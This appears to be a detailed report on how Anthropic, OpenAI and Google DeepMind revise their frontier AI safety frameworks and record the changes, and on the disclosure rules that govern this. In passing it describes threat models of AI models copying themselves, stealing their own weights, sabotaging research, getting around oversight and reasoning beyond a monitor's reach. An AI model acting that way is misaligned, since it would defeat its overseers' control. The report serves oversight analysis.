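In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold again because of a case that had come up in discussion, in which overall progress is constant or slowing but Anthropic estimates that it is still dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Version 3.1 seemed to count this as dramatic acceleration. Anthropic wrote that it would not treat the threshold as crossed in this case, since AI's contribution might just be offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

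It therefore added a second comparison. Progress must now be double the rate expected without AI and also double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The final condition is also stricter. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this "seems likely".

This is one of the better reasons in the log. Anthropic described a specific case and explained why it would not cross the threshold, but did not say how the old wording would have handled it. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A critic could respond that a company in this position already depends heavily on AI for its research, which is dangerous even if progress is flat. The policy partly covers that danger with a separate threshold for AI that could carry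 out sabotage in high-stakes settings.

Anthropic did not say who had raised the case. One candidate is METR (2026), which had reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR published two versions of that review in May and expected Anthropic to update the public report in line with the second. The log does not show whether this exchange influenced the new wording.

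### Two invented cases

Anthropic illustrated the arithmetic in a footnote to version 3.1. If computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the year's progress is 3 × 3, or 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81 times, so doubling the rate means reaching 81 times in one year, not 18.

In a hypothetical example, one company makes 81-fold progress in a year, but would have made 9-fold progress without AI. A second company makes 9-fold progress in a year, but would have made only 3-fold progress without AI. AI explains the whole difference in both cases. The historical baseline in this example is 9-fold progress a year, which was also the fastest sustained rate before AI helped.

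| Version | 81 times, against 9 without AI | 9 times, against 3 without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Met | Not met |
| 3.1 | Met | Probably met |
| 3.4 | Met, if further acceleration seems likely | Not met |

The second company has doubled its rate of progress compared with having no AI, because 3 × 3 is 9. That satisfies the main test in version 3.1. The entry includes the word "probably" because flat progress gives little reason to expect acceleration, though "could lead" is easy to satisfy. The company clearly fails under version 3.4, since it is moving no faster than before. The July revision therefore reversed a result of the April revision.

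The answers for the first company depend on the baseline, which Anthropic no longer states. The footnote's 9 times a year is only an example. If the 2018–2024 average was 35 times a year, as Anthropic estimated in 2024, then 81 times is about 1.2 years of progress, well short of the two that version 3.0 required. It still falls short if gains made after the main training run are left out, because the baseline is then about 12 times a year and two years of progress is about 140 times.

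Version 3.4 has the same problem. If the average increase was 35-fold a year, the fastest sustained rate was at least that high, and the first company would again need an increase of more than 1,000-fold. The company clearly meets the threshold only under version 3.1. Anthropic now refers to "aggregate capabilities" instead of effective compute and may measure them in a way that makes the old estimate irrelevant, but the log includes neither a current baseline nor a method for calculating one.

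### From "not yet" to met

Anthropic soon had to apply the new wording. Its August 2026 Risk Report lists the change first among its policy revisions, in section 1.3.1, "Updated threshold for automation of AI R&D", which takes up two pages at most. Elsewhere in the report, the company concluded that its research had sped up significantly but had not yet doubled in speed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its clearest evaluations also no longer registered gains because its models had reached the top of the scale.

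Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the company's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

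METR published that review on 5 November alongside a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and headcount. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

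Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

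Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in version 3.4. The central figures do not quite establish this. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, progress without it would now run at about 1.2 times the old rate. The actual rate, twice the old one, would be only about 1.7 times the rate without AI. A full doubling would require an overall rate of about 2.7 times the old one, near the top of METR's range. But AI was probably helping somewhat before October 2025, so the true rate without AI may be lower than this calculation assumes. Cotra's conclusion is therefore reasonable but not certain.

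In early November, as Cotra noted, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### Would the older wordings have given the same result?

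Any rate of progress that meets the threshold in version 3.4 also meets the one in version 3.1, which has fewer and weaker conditions. Progress might also have met the version 3.1 threshold sooner.

It is unclear whether the version 3.0 threshold would have been met. METR compared Anthropic's progress with its rate in 2024 and 2025, while version 3.0 used the rate from 2018 to 2024, and no published source converts between the two baselines. The version 3.0 threshold also depended on what a model could do, so an expectation about models that do not yet exist might not have met it.

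The 2024 wording accepted projections, but it tracked the world's most capable model and required growth of about 1,000 times in a year. Nobody outside the company can say whether the progress it expects is that fast. The lower figure METR obtained when it included other developers gives some reason for doubt. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

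The junior researcher threshold would probably have been met first. Anthropic was already struggling to rule it out in February, and under the old burden of proof, failing to rule it out had the same effect as crossing it. The Next Web reports that by August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, but this would have made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the threshold had not been met.

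The consequences of reaching the threshold also changed. In 2025, the framework called for at least ASL-4 security if the pace of progress doubled. Version 3.4 only recommends comparable protection for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans for this threshold include ambitious security research projects and comprehensive logs of its AI development.

For an outsider to tell whether the revisions mattered, Anthropic would have needed to state the baseline in the log as a number, along with the period and measure used to calculate it and an estimate of the current rate. It would also have needed to apply both the old and new wordings to its most capable model on the day of the change and report both results.

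Anthropic might consider some of these figures sensitive. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", and that could well apply to details of how fast its algorithms are improving. But competitors would learn almost nothing from one sentence on whether the new wording changed any model's status. Other readers would have learned a good deal from it in July 2026, because if METR is right that the models of 15 July may have crossed even the stricter threshold, they may also have crossed the one that Anthropic had replaced a week earlier.

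## Changes left out, called minor or made just before a release

Comparing successive wordings of the automated research threshold revealed changes that Anthropic had not listed. Outsiders have compared whole frameworks in the same way for all three companies, mostly after the larger revisions.

### How to compare two versions

To check a change log, a reader compares the old and new texts, lists the differences, and marks whether the company recorded each one fully, partly or not at all. Software can do most of the comparison when a revision is small. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's policy are so similar that a comparison quickly shows a difference in one footnote.

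When a framework has been rewritten, it works better to list each commitment in the old version and look for its counterpart in the new one. The search has to include footnotes. Google DeepMind explained in a footnote to version 2.0 of its framework why it had removed a whole risk domain, but the plain-text copy in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, omits the notes. Someone who relied on that copy would wrongly conclude that the company had given no reason.

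Several people and organisations make these comparisons, in different ways:

- Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, reread his analysis of OpenAI's first framework before he started on the second, then quoted old and new thresholds together.
- Zach Stein-Perlman did much the same in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), and noted where he thought OpenAI had never followed the old text.
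- Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), a piece of journalism, started from one promise in Anthropic's 2023 policy and checked what had become of it when the relevant model arrived.
- GovAI compared the structure of Anthropic's version 3.0 with that of the old policy, which suits a complete rewrite.
- METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies. It mainly compares them with one another, so it is better for finding what a framework lacks than what it has lost.
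- ConductAtlas, a tracking service, offers to send subscribers the changed wording when Google DeepMind's terms change. A person still has to work out whether the new words alter a duty.

### What OpenAI's appendix leaves out

thezvi warned readers not to rely on Appendix A as a change log because it is incomplete. He was right. His comparison and Stein-Perlman's turn up at least four changes that OpenAI's 12 items omit or only partly describe.

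| First framework | Version 2 | Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will also test versions of a model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse | No such requirement; tests should reflect the planned deployment and what a real attacker could use | Describes the new approach to testing, not the lost requirement |
| Qualified, independent third parties will audit the evaluations | Outside evaluation if OpenAI deems that a deployment warrants it | Not mentioned |
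| OpenAI will look for "unknown unknowns", dangers outside the named categories | Removed | Not mentioned |
| Autonomy is Critical if a model can survive and copy itself in the wild, steal its own weights or do AI research fully autonomously | AI self-improvement is Critical at a superhuman research agent, or at a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Defines Critical in general terms, with no mention of the higher bar |

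OpenAI had promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". This requirement was useful because further training on a narrow task can bring out abilities that clever prompting does not, so a test without it may underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model. Version 2 may keep part of the requirement, since an attacker who can fine-tune a model should count as a realistic one, but OpenAI now decides when the requirement applies.

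According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had ignored both this requirement and the promise of independent audits while they were in force. He called the new wording on outside review weaker but more honest. That seems fair, but it is also a good reason to have logged the change. If OpenAI had written that it was dropping a commitment because it had never followed it, readers would have had some evidence of how far to trust the remaining promises.

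The two critics disagreed about some of the removals. thezvi wanted to keep the "unknown unknowns" category, because without it OpenAI has to wait until a new danger becomes known and then revise the framework. Stein-Perlman thought the category had never made sense. thezvi also judged the biological and chemical thresholds stronger than before, and Stein-Perlman welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which the first framework covered in a single sentence. Neither comparison includes a reply from OpenAI.

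### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and each later level by the time it reached the one before. The company would then always know what would make its next model too dangerous for its current safeguards. In the detailed version, Anthropic said that before training an ASL-3 model it would set the capabilities that called for ASL-4 and the "warning sign evaluations" that would show when a model was getting close.

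Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. Obsolete reported the same day that the promise had gone.

Anthropic's accounts point to two different dates for when it dropped the promise. Anthropic first mentioned the promise in the log in the entry for version 2.1 (31 March 2025), where it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" it. But when Obsolete asked, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had redefined safety levels as sets of safeguards. If the promise lapsed with that revision, Anthropic logged the change five and a half months late, whereas the log was up to date if the promise lapsed in March.

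Anthropic's updates page left out part of the change made in version 2.1. In its note on that version, Anthropic announced a new commitment to review all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards, but did not mention the commitment that this replaced. Obsolete later added that a redline linked from the page does discuss the change. The page has no redline for version 2.1, so readers apparently had to open the one for version 2.2 to read about it.

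Anthropic also replied, correctly, that its current policy defines capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has one threshold for substantial help to state weapons programmes and another for dramatically faster AI progress. At least one critic who had said that ASL-4 was undefined withdrew the claim and apologised. But Obsolete pointed out that the policy lacked the detailed warning sign evaluations, which were half of the original promise. It also lacked a description of the ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic said it would add in a future update.

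The spokesperson objected to the suggestion that Anthropic can change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must propose a change, and the board must approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process makes a casual change less likely, but it doesn't notify outsiders when a change has happened, and that lack of notice was Obsolete's main complaint.

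### What Google DeepMind's posts leave out

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) listed Autonomy as one of four risk domains. A model reached the Autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain extra copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) has no such domain. The closest equivalent is two "instrumental reasoning" levels in the section on deceptive alignment, which depend on whether a model understands its situation and can get around oversight.

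The old and new thresholds measure different abilities. A model could follow a criminal's instructions to earn money, rent servers and copy itself without deceiving the criminal or evading anyone's monitoring. It would then have met the old threshold but not necessarily either of the new ones. Google DeepMind addressed this kind of misuse in its footnote, but readers of the release post would not know that it had removed the domain.

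A comparison of the two versions turns up three more changes that loosened the framework:

- **Testing interval.** In version 1.0 the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In version 2.0 it intends to test its most powerful models "regularly".
- **Safeguards that are not ready.** In version 1.0, if a model passed the warning tests too early, the company "would" put deployment or development on hold or take extra steps such as more precise testing. In version 2.0 its response "may" include a hold.
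- **Help for experts.** Version 1.0 had a separate threshold for models that help an expert develop a new biological threat. The only CBRN threshold in version 2.0 concerns actors with few resources.

Google DeepMind (2025) listed three "key updates" in its release post, and none of these changes is among them. One of the unlisted changes was the removal of its testing interval. By contrast, when Anthropic doubled its own interval less than four months earlier, in October 2024, it recorded both the change and a reason.

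The list also omits at least one change in the other direction. In version 1.0, the company was "exploring" whom to alert about a dangerous model. In version 2.0, it aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework keeps only the first of the two instrumental reasoning levels, as the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Its contents page lists no equivalent of the second level, which covered models whose reasoning a monitor can no longer oversee.

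Such models are the more worrying kind, so the log should have mentioned the second level, even if only to say where the company now deals with them. The practical loss is probably small, because Google DeepMind had set no safeguards for that level in version 2.0.

### The footnote that Anthropic called minor

On its updates page, Anthropic described version 2.2 as "a minor revision" that amended a footnote. The policy's main text still lists internal employees among the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand, but the amended footnote excludes many of them.

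In the log, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that insiders add little to the risks at this level. It wrote there and on the updates page that the standard no longer covered "sophisticated" insiders. The footnote defines these as insiders who have, or can request for a limited time, access to "systems that process model weights", so a new engineer can qualify, while a skilled hacker who can't get that access does not.

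Critics noticed within days, and made several objections:

- Anthropic did not say how many people could get this access, or what counts as a system that processes weights. If the phrase covers everyone who works with a model other than through a locked-down interface, it could take in a large share of the technical staff.
- Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. The policy still promises protection against organised cybercrime groups, which is hard to deliver if a well-placed employee's access is enough to steal the model.
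- Employees lost an easy way to judge the company's security, which was to ask whether they could steal the model themselves.
- ASL-3 security has to be good enough until a model reaches the next threshold. That range includes models that could do a junior researcher's job, which many companies and governments would like to have.

The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic had argued that the danger from such a model is sabotage inside the company, which requires no theft. But a careless or hostile developer who stole the model could use it to speed up their own research. The critics were not alarmed about Claude Opus 4 itself, and gave Anthropic credit for publishing a redline at all. They also thought other companies' security commitments were worse.

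The footnote also mattered in November 2025, when Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy, which lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers in scope. He argued that Anthropic keeps its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that executives at those companies could order staff to copy the weights.

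Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton added that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Another Anthropic employee also thought the update put this threat out of scope, and cited a US government definition of "insiders" that seemed broad enough to include people at a partner company.

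Habryka answered that the five to fifteen people he had asked took the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people. He estimated that under Anthropic's reading it covered 2,000 to 3,000. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to the *systems*, which is much easier to get for a company that owns the building. An Anthropic employee later wrote that partner staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights count as attackers in scope, and that the company seemed well protected against them.

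Anthropic may well be right that such a theft is unlikely. Even Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. But "minor" describes the length of the edit better than its effect. If readers' estimates of how many people a security standard leaves out can differ by a factor of 20 or more, Anthropic should have given at least a rough number when it made the change.

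The employee promised to push for clearer wording in the next version and had come to doubt that the policy should be so specific. Three months later, in version 3.0, Anthropic stopped prescribing detailed controls for future safety levels.

Anthropic also calls changes minor when they tighten its policy, so the label is not simply a way to hide weaker commitments. It described version 2.1 as "minor updates clarifying" which thresholds needed stronger safeguards, although the revision added a new threshold for helping state weapons programmes.

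Another footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2 helps explain the habit. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the company follows the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. Outsiders may therefore first learn how the company has been reading its own rule when it publishes a "clarification". The company's reading has not changed, but for anyone who had understood the old text differently, a commitment has been added or removed.

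### Revisions and release dates

Some revisions came very close to an event that gave the company a reason to hurry.

| Revision | What followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 2.0, 4 February 2025 | International AI summit in Paris | About a week |
| OpenAI 2, 15 April 2025 | Release of the o3 model | 1 day |
| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 protections | 8 days |
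| Anthropic 3.4, 8 July 2026 | The models of 15 July, which METR thinks may have met the research threshold | 7 days |

A short gap between a revision and a release is weak evidence by itself, because these companies release models so often. If a company releases a model every eight weeks, a revision on a random date has a one in seven chance of falling within the eight days before a release. The chance of it falling exactly one day before is only one in 56, so OpenAI probably coordinated its two dates. But companies coordinate dates for ordinary reasons, such as wanting a new model to be the first under the new rules. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) linked Google DeepMind's date to the Paris summit, where a new safety framework would make a good impression.

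It is more informative to ask whether the revision relaxed a rule that would have constrained the next model. It possibly did for o3. The old framework required tests of fine-tuned versions and independent audits. If Stein-Perlman is right that OpenAI had been ignoring both requirements, they were unlikely to delay o3, but the revision removed two promises that the company would otherwise have broken again the next day. OpenAI also seemed to be under time pressure. Obsolete cited a Financial Times report from the same month that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days.

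thezvi drew a more general lesson from the timing. He worried that if the framework ever got in the way of something OpenAI's leaders wanted to do, they could alter it and carry on. The dates do not show that they did this for o3, only that nothing in the process would have stopped them. The release of Astra in September 2026 suggests that rewriting the rules first is not always necessary, since OpenAI released that model without the update it had said it expected to make.

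Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is a clearer case, because the company relaxed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first announced that it was applying that standard. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic may have found that it could not meet the old standard in time for the release and lowered it. Or it may have examined the standard closely for the first time because it had to apply it, and decided that the old wording required more protection than the threats justified.

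The first explanation would also raise a question about compliance. Under the policy, once Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold, it had to apply ASL-3 security or interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If that happened with Claude Opus 4 before 14 May, the stricter standard applied. Critics who raised this also suggested innocent possibilities. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up, or it might have decided about the model after the revision.

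In its announcement of the new protections, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, and that it had anticipated such a step when it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It added in the accompanying report that it might return to ASL-2 if further testing allowed. The months of preparation make a last-minute panic less likely, but they also gave Anthropic plenty of time to revise the standard before the final week.

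Two facts would do much to settle the matter: when Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the threshold, and whether its security met the old standard on 13 May. Neither seems to be public.

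## What laws, codes and the companies' own rules require

Most of the unlogged changes described above date from early 2025, when no law required a company to explain a revision of its safety framework. California has required an explanation since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code promise to keep a change log. But OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document to satisfy these rules, so the duties may not apply to the frameworks that critics have been comparing line by line.

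The three sets of rules are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies that sign and provide models with "systemic risk" |
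| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for the underlying law, with enforcement a year later |
| Changes covered | "Material" modifications | "Material" modifications | Any update |
| What the company must record | The new text and a justification | The new text and a justification | How and why the framework changed, a version number and the date |
| Deadline | 30 days, to the public | 30 days, to the public | Five business days, to the EU's AI Office |
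| Must the reason rest on evidence? | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the Code; fines under the AI Act |

### California: a justification within 30 days

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers above a revenue threshold to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that the threshold includes affiliates' revenue, so Google's revenue counts towards Google DeepMind's.

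Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), points out that the law does not define "material modification". The company therefore decides first whether a change is material, and outsiders may not know that the question came up. The same section of the law requires a developer to describe in its framework how it determines that it has modified a model enough to require new public disclosures, but it does not require the developer to describe how it makes the same judgement about the framework itself.

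Moving a capability threshold is surely material and repairing a link is not, but other changes are harder to classify. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic used a footnote to exclude more insiders from its security standard. Anthropic called the revision minor, while one critic estimated that the exclusion covered thousands of people. A company that sincerely shared Anthropic's view of such a change could conclude that it owed no justification.

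The law also sets no standard for the justification. A developer does not have to cite evidence, list its changes, number its versions or keep old ones online. It could probably comply by writing that a new rule gives it more flexibility, which would count as convenience in this report's classification. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

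A separate rule gives some protection against dishonest reasons for changes. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could break this rule by attributing a change to tests it never ran. It could avoid that risk by not mentioning tests, so the rule may discourage specific claims.

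The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the state's Attorney General to seek the penalty. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. The penalty also applies when a developer fails to follow its own framework, so companies have a reason to be careful about what they promise in it.

### New York may add detail

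New York's legislators copied California's sentence on material modifications almost word for word. In their findings, they called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", but they did not say what a standard justification would contain.

An office within New York's Department of Financial Services could fill that gap, because it may adopt rules to implement the act and consider further publication requirements. A useful rule would define "material" and require companies to submit a redline with each justification. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that the department may seek a leading role in regulating AI, as it has in cybersecurity for almost a decade.

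New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both state laws could still face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

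### The EU Code: how and why

The EU Code is the only one of the three that calls for a change log and the only one that covers every update, however small. For example, Google DeepMind's correction of a broken link in March 2025 would need an entry with a version number and a date.

Companies do not have to sign the Code, but the AI Act, the law behind it, applies to them either way, and those that don't sign can show that they comply by other means. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies of this size, the maximum is far more than either state can impose, but the fine is for breaking the Act, and a poor change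 log might not be enough to prove a breach.

The Code requires signatories to say why they changed their frameworks, but not to support the reason with evidence. It does require them to gather suitable evidence. They must assess their frameworks every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if they have reason to believe that the framework or their adherence to it has become materially weaker. A serious incident or near miss can be such a reason.

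In the assessment, the company considers whether the framework suits its current models and those it expects over the next year. It also records any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. Under the Code, a company in Anthropic's position in October 2024 would have to document its missed testing deadline but could leave it out of the change log.

Signatories must give the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, their full framework and every update to it, but the Code does not require them to send the yearly assessment automatically. They have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code does not say whether the summary must include the change log, so the public may not see the reasons for a change even when the AI Office has a complete log that explains it well.

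Companies could do better with little effort. METR (2025) drafted an example framework that marks which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. Its last section covers what should prompt an assessment, what the assessment should contain, and a change log.

### Which document the duties cover

New York's act defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both seem to fit that definition. But the act requires a developer to publish only "a" framework, and both companies have chosen other documents to meet that requirement.

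OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under California law. It also serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains for the EU. When it announced the document, OpenAI left practices that go beyond the law to the Preparedness Framework. Under this division, OpenAI could rewrite the Preparedness Framework without a legal duty to justify the changes.

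The two documents may be hard to keep separate in practice. In the Frontier Governance Framework, a model reaches the highest tier for cyber offence if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. This nearly matches the Critical threshold that Astra met. If OpenAI moves the Critical threshold in its planned rewrite, it will have to either revise the legal document too and justify the change, or use two definitions of the same danger.

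There are good reasons to keep legal compliance documents separate from voluntary frameworks, since the laws cover much smaller disasters. New York's definition of catastrophic risk starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and the company says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures.

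OpenAI's legal document and its Preparedness Framework also cover different subjects. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so the legal document covers it, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory", sets out no separate tiers for it, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Readers could easily miss that OpenAI has returned to the subject, because neither document presents this as a change.

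But companies also have a less admirable reason to separate the two. California can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own legal framework, so the safest approach is to write that document in general terms and put ambitious promises elsewhere. OpenAI writes in the Frontier Governance Framework that it "may solicit" input from outside experts and relies on "a variety of techniques" to decide whether it needs more safeguards. A company can change its practices a good deal without contradicting language like this, so it will seldom have to make a material modification and justify it.

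Anthropic separated its documents earlier, in December 2025, when it announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It supported SB 53 partly because the law would ensure that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months after the announcement, the company rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped its main commitment. It explained why in a post, but if the policy is outside SB 53, as Anthropic's division of documents implies, the law did not require that post.

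It is unclear whether Google relies on the Frontier Safety Framework or on a separate document to comply with California's law. This matters for version 3.1, which Google DeepMind published on 17 April 2026, when the law was already in force. If Google relies on the framework, it probably had to publish a justification by 17 May for the new tracked levels and higher security standard. It could argue that it did, because the log and the paragraphs added to its old blog post give at least a brief reason for each of those changes. The EU standard would be harder to meet, because under the Code the reasons should be in the log itself, and four of the log's six entries give none.

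### Have the compliance documents changed?

The May 2026 edition of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no version number or change log. That would be normal for a first edition, but California's law had been in force for almost five months when OpenAI published the framework. In its announcement, OpenAI explains the new document's purpose but does not identify the document it had relied on until then or compare the new one with anything older. If there was an earlier document, replacing it would be hard to describe as immaterial.

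OpenAI promises to record the changes and justifications for future material updates in a change log and to publish them within 30 days. It will also present these updates to the board of its Irish subsidiary and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This promise is clearer than any it makes for the Preparedness Framework, and it goes slightly beyond California's rule by specifying a change log. It is narrower than the EU Code, which also covers immaterial updates. OpenAI may keep a more complete log in the full version for the AI Office.

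OpenAI's legal department oversees these updates and decides which are necessary. The company has also promised a yearly assessment, based on factors such as new laws, changes in what models can do, better safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. A log that linked each change to one of those factors would be more informative than the Preparedness Framework's. The first assessment under California's law is due by 1 January 2027.

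Anthropic's compliance framework may have changed since the company announced it in December 2025. In the announcement, Anthropic listed the risks the framework covers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. The company's transparency page, last updated on 23 July 2026, lists the same risks plus harmful manipulation.

Anthropic may have added a whole category of risk in the intervening months, or the first announcement may have left one out. The transparency page offers some support for the second explanation, since it lists a February 2026 update to the Responsible Scaling Policy but only the original December publication for the compliance framework. If Anthropic did add the category, the change was almost certainly material, and the company had to publish a justification within 30 days. A dated change log would show whether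 the category was added.

The addition would fit the EU Code, which requires signatories to address manipulation. Anthropic had announced that it intended to sign the Code. A company has a good reason to add a category if a regulator requires it, though that reason isn't based on evidence about the company's models.

### What the companies promise on their own

Anthropic's voluntary policy commits it to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect, and to "record the differences from the prior draft" in the change log. Readers can therefore see changes sooner than California law requires, since a developer there may follow new rules for up to 30 days before publishing them. But Anthropic promises to record only the differences, not the reasons for them, so it complied with this policy when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and did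 not say why. Without a reason, the same entry would not meet the EU Code's requirements for a change log.

Anthropic therefore gives the reasons in its log by choice. It deserves some credit for this, since most entries include one. Its policy requires a complete list of changes, but Anthropic could stop giving reasons without breaking that policy.

OpenAI has promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year. Version 2 is dated 15 April 2025, so a review was due by April 2026. The company could have kept this promise by reviewing the document without changing it, and outsiders would be unable to tell that from a missed review. OpenAI has not promised to publish the result of a review or to explain any resulting revision.

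Google DeepMind's promise is the most relevant to evidence. Its yearly review is supposed to draw on research, evaluation results and the company's record of following the framework. These sources could support almost any sensible revision, and citing them would move many of the company's log entries to the top category. However, the promise covers only what the company considers in its review, so the company can keep it without citing any of these sources in the log.

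Anthropic goes further on outside checks. About once a year, it must commission a third party to assess whether it has followed its policy's main procedural commitments. Keeping the change log is a procedural commitment, so a reviewer could compare two versions of the policy and report any differences that Anthropic failed to record. The review would not cover whether the reasons for the changes were sound, because Anthropic excludes "substantive outcomes" from it.

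The policy also does not require Anthropic to publish this review, though Anthropic must ask outside reviewers of its Risk Reports for a written report and publish it. METR's published reviews cover the Risk Reports, so they show whether METR agrees with Anthropic about risk, but not whether Anthropic keeps its records properly.

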